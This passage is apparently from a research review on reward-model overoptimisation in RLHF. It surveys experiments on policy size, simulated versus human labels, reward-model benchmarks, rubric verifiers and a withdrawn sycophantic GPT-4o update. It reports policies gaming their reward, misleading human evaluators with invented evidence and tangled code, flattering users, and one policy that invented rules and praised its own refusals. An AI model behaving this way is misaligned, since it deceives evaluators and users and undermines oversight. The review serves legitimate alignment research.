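Most experiments on overoptimisation use policies much smaller than the models that companies deploy, so it matters how the results change with policy size. A larger policy might find a proxy's errors sooner and exploit them more thoroughly, but it also writes better responses before any optimisation, so it has less to gain from the proxy and might not overoptimise any more than a small one.

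### Two policies against a fixed proxy

Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a 12-million-parameter proxy, using both best-of-n and PPO. They repeated the PPO comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy and got similar results.

The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less before its peak, most visibly under best-of-n. Both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the researchers had thought the larger policy might peak at a much smaller divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also almost the same for both policies. It should have been wider for the larger policy if that policy had been better at exploiting the proxy.

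After the same number of PPO steps, the larger policy had a lower KL divergence than the smaller one. Since both peaked at about the same KL divergence, the larger policy probably took more steps to reach its peak.

Gao and colleagues offer a possible explanation based on earlier work that treats RLHF as Bayesian inference. Bayesian inference starts with a prior probability for each possibility, multiplies it by a factor that reflects the evidence, and rescales the results so they sum to one. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty has the same form, with the starting policy as the prior and the proxy's scores as the evidence. A larger policy may simply be a better prior, because it imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, while the evidence stays the same.

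The formula assumes a KL penalty, but these runs didn't use one. Gao and colleagues still apply the formula to them, relying on their less certain finding that a penalty acts like early stopping.

A better prior doesn't by itself explain why the peaks coincided. In the earlier toy case, responses A, B and C have true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy wrongly scores C highest. The table shows the results of optimising three starting policies against this proxy, weakening the KL penalty until true quality peaks.

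| Starting probabilities of A, B and C | Quality at the start | Quality at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, 49%, 2% | 0.743 | 0.818 | 0.38 |
| 69%, 29%, 2% | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.18 |
| 69%, 30%, 1% | 0.805 | 0.864 | 0.24 |

The second policy starts better, gains less and peaks at about half the KL divergence. The third writes C half as often and peaks later and higher. A larger policy could both have less left to gain than a smaller one and write fewer of the bad responses that the proxy overrates. The similar peaks in the real experiment might therefore come from these two effects cancelling out. If so, other policy sizes could give a different result.

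Gao and colleagues described their test as brief and warned that two sizes might not be enough to reveal a trend. They never tested a policy larger than the gold model, which also had 6 billion parameters.

### How later work used the result

Wolf and colleagues cited this finding to help justify using a 410-million-parameter policy in their experiments on repeated retraining. They wrote that policy size had not affected the shape of the overoptimisation curve. But their policy was about a third the size of the smaller one that Gao and colleagues tested, and it came from a different model family. This doesn't undermine their comparisons between ways of retraining, which all used the same policy, but the same choices may not work best for a policy a hundred times larger.

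Other experiments support parts of the original result. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters against the same proxy, and both overoptimised. Online training also kept its advantage over training on a fixed dataset when the policy was larger.

*Does RLHF Scale?* compared policies with about 9 billion, 32 billion and 200 billion parameters. With a reward model of fixed size, the larger policies gained less from RLHF. This fits the idea that larger policies have less to gain, and extends it to a much wider range of sizes. But the researchers measured the gains on benchmarks, where a policy that starts near the maximum score has little room to improve, whatever the quality of its reward model. They also didn't compare how far each policy could be optimised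 before its quality declined.

Larger policies don't always gain less. Ono and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia policy on Reddit summaries, using ordinary reinforcement learning against a 1-billion-parameter proxy, and its win rate rose from 46.4% to 87.3%. This policy started 21 percentage points higher than the 2.8-billion-parameter one and still gained slightly more. GPT-4.1 Nano was the gold model in both cases. They trained the larger policy only once, and its final win rate doesn't show whether performance had already peaked.

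### Larger policies that declined sooner

Raychev and colleagues found the clearest sign that larger policies can overoptimise sooner. They trained story-writing policies with online DPO and a generative judge, keeping the judge at 4 billion parameters and varying the policy from 0.6 billion to 8 billion.

With a judge that reasons before its verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold rating peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's near step 320. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of the run, at about step 460. The largest policy still had the highest peak of the four, but a developer who used the same number of steps for every size would have trained it for far too long.

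With a judge that gives only a verdict, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at step 450, and its run may have ended before any decline began. Each increase in policy size also shifted the difference in peak rating between the two kinds of judge further in favour of the verdict-only judge.

The type of judge also affected whether the policy or the judge should be larger. The table compares two ways of dividing 12 billion parameters between them, scoring each run by the average of its five highest gold ratings.

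| Judge type | 8B policy, 4B judge | 4B policy, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict-only | 1,645 | 1,513 |
| Reasoning | 1,402 | 1,488 |

Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses sooner, but say their curves don't show the mechanism. Each curve comes from one training run, and the gold judge may favour the verdict-only policies for the reasons given in the previous section.

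Older work outside language models supports the idea that more capable policies exploit a reward more. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained reinforcement learning agents in four simulated environments: traffic control, COVID response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed reward functions by hand and varied the agents' parameter counts by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the environment.

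In one traffic simulation, agents controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal was to shorten the average commute, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller agents learned to merge while slowing the other traffic only slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Because the highway carried much more traffic than the ramp, this raised the average speed, but the stuck cars made the average commute longer.

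For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents became larger. In four of those cases, it fell suddenly at a particular size, when the agent switched to a different strategy. For the remaining four proxies, the true reward did not fall with size. In the Atari game, for instance, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew more skilfully, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised their true score.

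Pan and colleagues got similar results when they made agents more capable in other ways, such as training them for longer or letting them choose actions more precisely. The proxy and the true reward were usually positively correlated even when larger agents did worse, so a good correlation among ordinary outcomes did not prevent overoptimisation.

These results show why comparing two policy sizes can miss a serious problem. If both are below or both are above the size at which the strategy changes, their curves can look alike. But the agents in these experiments started from random parameters, not from a policy trained on human demonstrations, so a larger one didn't begin with better behaviour. Their rewards also contained fixed mistakes that the researchers had chosen, whereas a learned reward model's mistakes depend on its data.

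### Larger policies that did no worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of policy sizes than Gao and colleagues did and found little change in the rate of exploitation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained Qwen2.5 policies with 7 billion, 14 billion and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. GPT-4o-mini provided the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models from different companies served as the reference.

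Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had just begun to credit and calculated the share, weighted by importance, that all three reference models judged the policy had not met. At every policy size, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points during training, to well over half.

The larger policies nevertheless gave better answers. All three reached similar scores from GPT-4o-mini, but the larger ones scored higher with the reference models, so their final GPT-4o-mini scores were less inflated. The reference score peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter policy and step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The largest policy's reference score was highest at step 400, when its run ended, so it had not yet begun to decline. This is the opposite of the pattern with Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judge, but both results come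 from one run per size.

Mahmoud and colleagues' measure describes what a policy has recently learned, not its overall quality. A policy can keep improving even when most of its new credit is undeserved, if the rest reflects real gains and nothing else gets worse. The steady rate across policy sizes therefore doesn't mean the policies overoptimised equally.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested policies that answer questions about images and found that reward hacking decreased with policy size but didn't disappear. With the better of two reward designs, a 32-billion-parameter policy still had a reward hacking rate of 11.9% in the most favourable setting. With the other design, which rewarded only the outcome, training made the responses of a policy that size worse on average.

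The largest benefit from size appeared in training without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy moved much further from its starting point than larger policies did with the same settings, and it began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter policy was less prone to overoptimise, and with the IPO loss it did so little or not at all.

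The researchers also measured how well a response's length alone predicted its implied reward. Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter policy than for the larger ones. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features such as length, which can mislead it on responses unlike the training data.

### Why the results need not conflict

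Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues compared them at the same training step. These comparisons can give different answers if policies of different sizes move away from the initial policy at different speeds. Suppose the distance d, the square root of the KL divergence, grows steadily with training, as it roughly did in Gao and colleagues' PPO runs. The 8-billion-parameter policy's peak at step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy's peak at step 320 would then fall at the same KL divergence if the larger policy moved about 2.5 times as fast.

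We can't check from the published data whether the larger policy moved faster in Raychev and colleagues' runs. Their surviving KL records have been smoothed and processed in other ways that nobody can fully reconstruct, and some of the values are negative, which a true KL divergence can't be. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the larger policy moved more slowly, so a difference in speed would have to be in the opposite direction here. That could happen, because online DPO and PPO update the policy differently, and the learning rate also affects the updates.

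KL divergence isn't a perfect common scale either, because large and small policies start from different output distributions. At ten nats, one might produce answers unlike any in the proxy's training data, while the other mostly produces more of the good answers it could already give.

In DPO, the policy's probabilities also define the implied reward, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models withstand more optimisation, which could be enough to explain why the 6.9-billion-parameter DPO policy did better. The improvement would then be an effect of reward model size, even though the experiment varied the size of the policy.

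Some reinforcement learning experiments also change the size of another network along with the policy's, so they don't isolate the effect of policy size. In one set of runs by Bai and colleagues, each policy was trained against a reward model of the same size. Pan and colleagues kept their reward functions fixed but enlarged the network that estimates future reward along with the one that chooses actions, so their larger agents may have learned faster partly because their estimates were better.

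The kind of error in the reward may also matter. Any policy can write a longer answer, so policies of every size can exploit a proxy that overrates length. But only the larger agents found the strategy of stopping the cars on the ramp. If most of a small proxy's errors are easy to exploit, policy size could make little difference, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A more accurate proxy might have only errors that are hard to find, which would give capable policies an advantage. Gao and colleagues' test with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gives some evidence against this, but only for the same two policies.

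### A sweep that would separate the causes

A better test would take policies of several sizes and train each against the same proxies, which would also vary in size. It would use one gold model larger than all the policies and proxies. The proxies should be trained on equal numbers of responses from each starting policy, since otherwise some policies' responses would be less like the proxies' training data than others'.

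To separate starting quality from capability, the researchers could train some of the larger policies on fewer demonstrations, so that they start with the same gold score as a smaller one. If those policies still peaked at a lower KL divergence, a better start couldn't be the reason.

Running best-of-n as well as reinforcement learning would also help with this. Policy size can affect best-of-n only through the responses the starting policy already writes. If larger policies peaked sooner under reinforcement learning but not under best-of-n, the difference would have to come from training. Each run should record the step, KL divergence, proxy score and gold score together, and the researchers should try several learning rates at each policy size.

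Experimenters would also need to repeat each run. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained coding policies with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters in settings that contained loopholes. They recorded the first step at which at least half of a policy's responses exploited a loophole. This step varied considerably between runs with identical settings. When they used five runs to predict the median step for five others with the same settings, the prediction was off by about 24% on average. A policy that cheated more often at the start could take longer to reach the halfway mark, so experimenters can't rely on checking the starting policy instead of training it.

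Testing five policy sizes against three proxy sizes, with ten repetitions of each pairing, would require 150 reinforcement learning runs at a single learning rate. Mahmoud and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter run used 32 GPUs for about four days, or roughly 3,000 GPU-hours. Ten runs at that size against each of the three proxies would take over 90,000 GPU-hours, ten times as much as Deng and colleagues used for all 325 runs.

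Small runs might replace some of the large ones. Deng and colleagues fitted a simple simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter policy and used it to predict when 4-billion-parameter policies would reach the halfway mark under eight new training setups. Its median prediction was off by 11.3% on average, a smaller error than that of the prediction from five real runs. But the simulator needs sample responses from the larger policy before that policy is trained, and it tracks a kind of cheating that a program can detect. Because it is fitted only to small runs, it might also miss a strategy that appears only in larger policies.

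## How far the results transfer to people and deployed systems

Even a full sweep of policy and proxy sizes would measure quality with a gold model, while a developer wants to know whether people will like and benefit from the system it releases. For the results to transfer, the gold model has to behave like human labellers, and the labellers' judgements have to reflect what people want. The tests that developers run on a reward model also have to predict how good a policy it will train, and results from small research policies have to hold for much stronger ones. At each step, the general pattern of quality rising and then falling could carry over even if the fitted coefficients, such as Gao and colleagues' α and β, do not.

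### The same methods with human and simulated labels

Several of the experiments above borrowed prompts or a gold model from the AlpacaFarm toolkit. The paper that introduced it, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), also tested how well simulated labels substitute for human ones. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 10,000 demonstrations and had it write pairs of responses to 10,000 other instructions. Crowdworkers and language models separately labelled the pairs, and the researchers ran the same training methods on both sets of labels. People then compared responses from the policies trained on human labels with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model, on 805 instructions. Simulated annotators did the same for the policies trained on simulated labels.

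The researchers simulated 13 annotators, each using a different prompt for GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003. Two of the GPT-4 prompts asked the model to prefer longer or shorter responses. For the training labels, the researchers also flipped 25% of the choices at random. A thousand simulated training labels cost $6, compared with $300 for human ones.

Before any flipping, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. But the researchers had selected these people by hiring the 16 of 34 workers who agreed with them most often in a qualifying test. They later dismissed one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time.

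The table shows how often each policy's response beat Davinci003's. Expert iteration trains a policy on its own best-of-n responses, and binary FeedME trains it on the preferred response from each pair.

| Method | Simulated labels and judges | Human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT on 52,000 demonstrations | 39.2% | 40.7% |
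| SFT on 10,000 demonstrations (starting policy) | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |

Across the six models in the table and five existing models, including GPT-4, the rank correlation between the two columns was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. The researchers hadn't trained the five existing models, so only the judge differed between their two scores. For the six models alone, the correlation was 0.94, because the two SFT models, which are next to each other in the ranking, swapped places.

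The ranking of methods therefore transferred well, although six models is a small sample and all started from the same LLaMA model. The size of the gains transferred less reliably. PPO improved on the starting policy by 10 or 11 percentage points in both columns, but expert iteration gained 5.2 points in simulation and only 1.4 with people.

### Why a consistent annotator hid the decline

With human labels, win rates rose and then fell as the policies reached higher proxy scores. The 13 annotators with flipped labels reproduced this pattern. When the researchers used a single GPT-4 prompt for both labels and verdicts, win rates kept rising. Best-of-1,024 also looked much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result.

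GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as the 13 simulated annotators did, but it was far more consistent. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one verdict on a pair differed from the majority of three others from the same source. This happened about 35% of the time for people, 43% for the simulated annotators with flips, 26% for them without flips, and 10% for GPT-4.

A reward model can learn a consistent annotator's preferences more accurately than an inconsistent one's from the same number of comparisons, which leaves the policy fewer errors to exploit. A label that is wrong a quarter of the time carries at most 0.19 bits of information about the annotator's actual preference, compared with 1 bit for a clean label. In 10,000 noisy comparisons, some irrelevant feature may also be more common among the preferred responses by chance. A reward model that learns to reward this feature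 may keep rewarding it however much of it the policy produces.

Further tests with best-of-n showed that the random label flips mattered more than the variety of annotators. Win rates kept rising with the 13 annotators when the researchers left out the flips, while GPT-4's labels seemed to produce overoptimisation when flips were added. Yet flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the annotators' agreement with the human majority from 65% to about 58%, so the simulator with the more realistic curve agreed less with people on individual pairs.

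This match was partly by design. The researchers tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of the labels and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimisation. Higher rates produced more of it. The choice of noise level therefore affects where the peak falls, so the simulation can't be used to predict how far a policy can safely be optimised against human labels. The best KL penalty weight didn't transfer either. It was 0.02 with human labels and 0.002 with simulated ones, partly because the two reward models' scores had different scales.

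Overoptimisation doesn't require noisy labels, since Gao and colleagues found it with perfectly consistent ones. They used proxies with at most half as many parameters as the gold model and drew up to 60,000 samples per prompt. Dubois and colleagues used a reward model as large as the policy and stopped at 1,024 samples, or 5.9 nats. Win rates under the single GPT-4 annotator might have fallen with more optimisation or a smaller reward model.

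The PPO policy trained on noisy simulated labels transferred poorly to human judges, who preferred it to Davinci003 only 43% of the time, slightly less often than they preferred the starting policy. They preferred a policy trained on the single GPT-4 annotator's labels 50% of the time, and one trained on human labels 55% of the time. The noisy simulator is useful for comparing methods, but a developer who wants a good policy from simulated labels should therefore use a consistent annotator.

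Gao and colleagues questioned whether the gold-model design would transfer, because reward models' errors may be correlated. Their gold model and proxies were all based on GPT-3, so a proxy might share errors with the gold model that it wouldn't share with people. When Ono and colleagues rescored their policies with different judges, the methods stayed in the same order but the win rates changed considerably, much as they did in the AlpacaFarm comparison.

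### When the labels themselves are wrong

Human labels can also differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, because their experiment treats the labels as the truth. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball when it wasn't, which would count as success in an experiment that uses human approval as its ground truth.

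To detect such errors, researchers need tasks with known answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two:

- **Reading comprehension:** a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy read a passage from QuALITY, a dataset of long texts, then chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. One reward model had learned from people's evaluations of such arguments, and another from general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, the website later renamed LMArena.
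- **Programming:** a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek policy wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a programming benchmark. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for the problem, of which there were 34 on average. During training, the policy got a reward for passing the two easiest tests.

The programming reward was meant to imitate human evaluators, who wrote only two or three simple tests per program in a pilot study. It correlated more strongly with people's verdicts (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

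The researchers then hired 35 people to evaluate the reading answers and 10 students to evaluate the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer, with the passage available, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run. The table shows how their judgements changed after PPO. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

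| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' correctness hardly improved, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. When the policies were trained on the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. Evaluators used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions and spent slightly longer on programs than before, so they weren't trying less hard.

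The trained reading policy's arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence, including statistics, and fewer contradictions. The programming policy wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that still passed the evaluators' own tests. When the researchers trained policies on true correctness instead, the policies became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people much less often.

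The experiment shows that human approval can fail in the same way as a learned proxy. It measured people's judgements only before and after training, so it doesn't show a curve with a peak.

### A rerun with the full passages

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the experiment's code. The reading passages average about 5,000 tokens, but the training program cut them to about 480. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right. In the rerun, trained policies chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

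Chandna and colleagues then repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model. With roughly the original setup, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% after they switched to Llama 3.1, gave the policy and the reward model the full passage, and had the policy reason before answering.

To test whether the missing text had caused the original result, the researchers kept the new model but shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The full passages therefore explain most of the gain in accuracy. The critique's summary attributes the original decline entirely to the missing text, but the missing text alone doesn't explain it. The switch to Llama 3.1 or the reasoning step may also have mattered, but the researchers didn't test these separately.

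Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the human evaluations, the runs with the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. In the programming experiment, the training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited answers to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The original paper's first author told them that hiding the passage was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text either. They reply that those judges had other information to check the arguments against.

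People still accepted more wrong answers from these policies. But a policy that can't find the right answer can increase its reward mainly by becoming more persuasive, so the increases of 18 to 24 points in the false positive rate shouldn't be taken as typical of RLHF. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they question how strongly ordinary training on annotators' judgements produces misleading behaviour.

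*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern from another RLHF experiment. After training, evaluators gave more than 80% of responses the top rating, a 48% increase over the baseline. In a marketplace setting, the trained model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers rarely train a policy against every reward model they are considering. They usually compare the reward models' accuracy on a benchmark of labelled pairs, such as RewardBench (2,985 prompts). This works only if training against the more accurate model also produces the better policy.

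Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each had learned from the same comparisons with a different share of the labels flipped. The models took turns as the gold model while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, the researchers calculated

(gold score after optimising against the proxy − starting gold score) / (gold score after optimising against the gold model − starting gold score).

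If optimising against the gold model raises the gold score by 2 points and optimising against the proxy raises it by 1.2, the ratio is 0.6. A negative ratio means that optimising against the proxy made the policy worse.

The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy on RewardBench and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. The paper also reports Kendall's correlation, which implies that the more accurate of two proxies gave the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-n and 73% with PPO. Some proxies with similar accuracy still gave very different results.

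For best-of-n, accuracy was most predictive on test pairs that compared a middling response with a poor one, but for PPO, which moves the policy further, the most predictive pairs compared a very good response with a middling one. An ordinary benchmark may therefore be least informative about the responses that a heavily optimised policy produces.

These ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in their random label noise. Real reward models also differ in their training data, size and biases, so accuracy may be a worse guide when choosing between them. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used existing reward models to train versions of the same language model, then had Chatbot Arena users vote on the responses. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce policies that people liked less. The top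 models' scores cover a narrow range, so other differences between them could easily matter more, and the result needn't mean that accuracy is harmful.

Frick and colleagues also tested reward models on tasks where a program can check the answer. For each prompt, they sampled 32 responses from one language model and paired correct responses with incorrect ones. On a set of programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter reward model preferred the correct response 74% of the time, while a 340-billion-parameter model did so only 49% of the time. The larger model scored 65% on mathematics, so an average across the two subjects can hide a weakness that a policy could exploit.

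On the same programming problems, many of the reward models showed overoptimisation under best-of-n with no more than 32 samples, or 2.5 nats. The ground truth was a set of tests, so the decline can't be an artefact of using another reward model as the judge. The decline depends on the choice of prompts, because the researchers removed most prompts on which nearly all or nearly none of the responses were correct.

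The later checkpoint of Raychev and colleagues' judge was more accurate than the earlier one but trained a worse policy, which fits the same pattern. Developers can use accuracy to reject poor reward models, but not to decide how far to optimise against a good one.

### Criteria checked by stronger models

The rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues is closer to current practice than the summarisation experiments. Each prompt has a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. A language model, called the training verifier, judges which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. The runs that compared policy sizes used medical questions and a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini. The main runs all used the 7-billion-parameter policy and added science questions and a strong verifier, gpt-oss-120b.

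The panel of three reference models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, was not used in training. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier agreed with it on 92% of criteria in both subjects.

Under the weak verifier, the share of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected rose in science as well as in medicine, from 63% to 75%. Under the strong verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 28% in both subjects, with no upward trend.

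Both verifiers made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

The decline also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians. With the weak verifier, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong verifier, the score was still rising at the end of training.

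But a better verifier couldn't make up for a poor rubric. The panel of three models compared the policy's answers before and after medical training with the strong verifier. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged overall quality without a rubric, it preferred the starting policy's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy scored 1.1 points higher than the starting policy for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness, 1.1 lower for relevance and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

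About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A policy could therefore raise its score by adding more material, even if some of it was wrong. Models also made the judgements without rubrics, and the researchers had compared the panel with human experts only on individual criteria, so people might not dislike the longer answers as much as the models did.

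Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't need a gold model. They added the rubric to the policy's prompt, sampled ten responses, and measured how much less likely the policy was to write them without the rubric. This gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak verifier, the training reward didn't reveal this peak because it kept rising until the end of the run or very close to it.

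The experiment shows that overoptimisation can occur with newer training methods and much stronger judges. It doesn't test whether Gao and colleagues' formulas still hold, because its curves plot reward against training steps instead of KL divergence. The policies were also far smaller than the models that companies deploy, and each configuration had only one run.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

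Evidence from deployed systems is much less controlled. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Researchers call this tendency to agree with or flatter users sycophancy.

The same paper describes earlier work by Sharma and colleagues on how RLHF may cause sycophancy. In the comparisons Anthropic had released, human raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising against reward models trained on human preferences sometimes made responses more agreeable but less truthful. The error is in the labels, so a gold model trained on the same preferences might score the flattery as an improvement.

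OpenAI's withdrawal of the update is consistent with overoptimisation but doesn't establish it. To show that further optimisation caused the problem, OpenAI would need to compare versions from different stages of training, with a reward score and a separate measure of quality for each. A change in the training data or in the balance between several rewards could also make a model more flattering, even with no more optimisation than before. Researchers also can't use a single withdrawn update to estimate the KL divergence at which quality peaks.

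Results from paid annotators may not carry over to models trained on users' own ratings. Chandna and colleagues treat the two kinds of feedback as importantly different, and attribute the misleading behaviour already seen in deployed systems to training on user feedback. A user rating a reply about their own plans or beliefs has more reason to reward flattery than an annotator comparing two answers to a stranger's question.

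### Policies that can manipulate the reward model

Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for policies able to manipulate the reward model, and suggested that this ability might cause sudden changes that break the trends seen in weaker models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes how a model might gain this ability by learning many small shortcuts and coming to treat the evaluator as separate from the task. Liu and colleagues' policy invented rules and praised its own refusals. This shows how effective a trick aimed at the judge can be, but not whether the policy had any representation of the judge.

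Companies now deploy models far more capable than any that Gao and colleagues trained, which makes overoptimisation a more pressing concern. A policy that can use information about its grader may not have to find each of the grader's errors by trial and error, so its gold score could fall much sooner than a curve fitted to weaker policies predicts.
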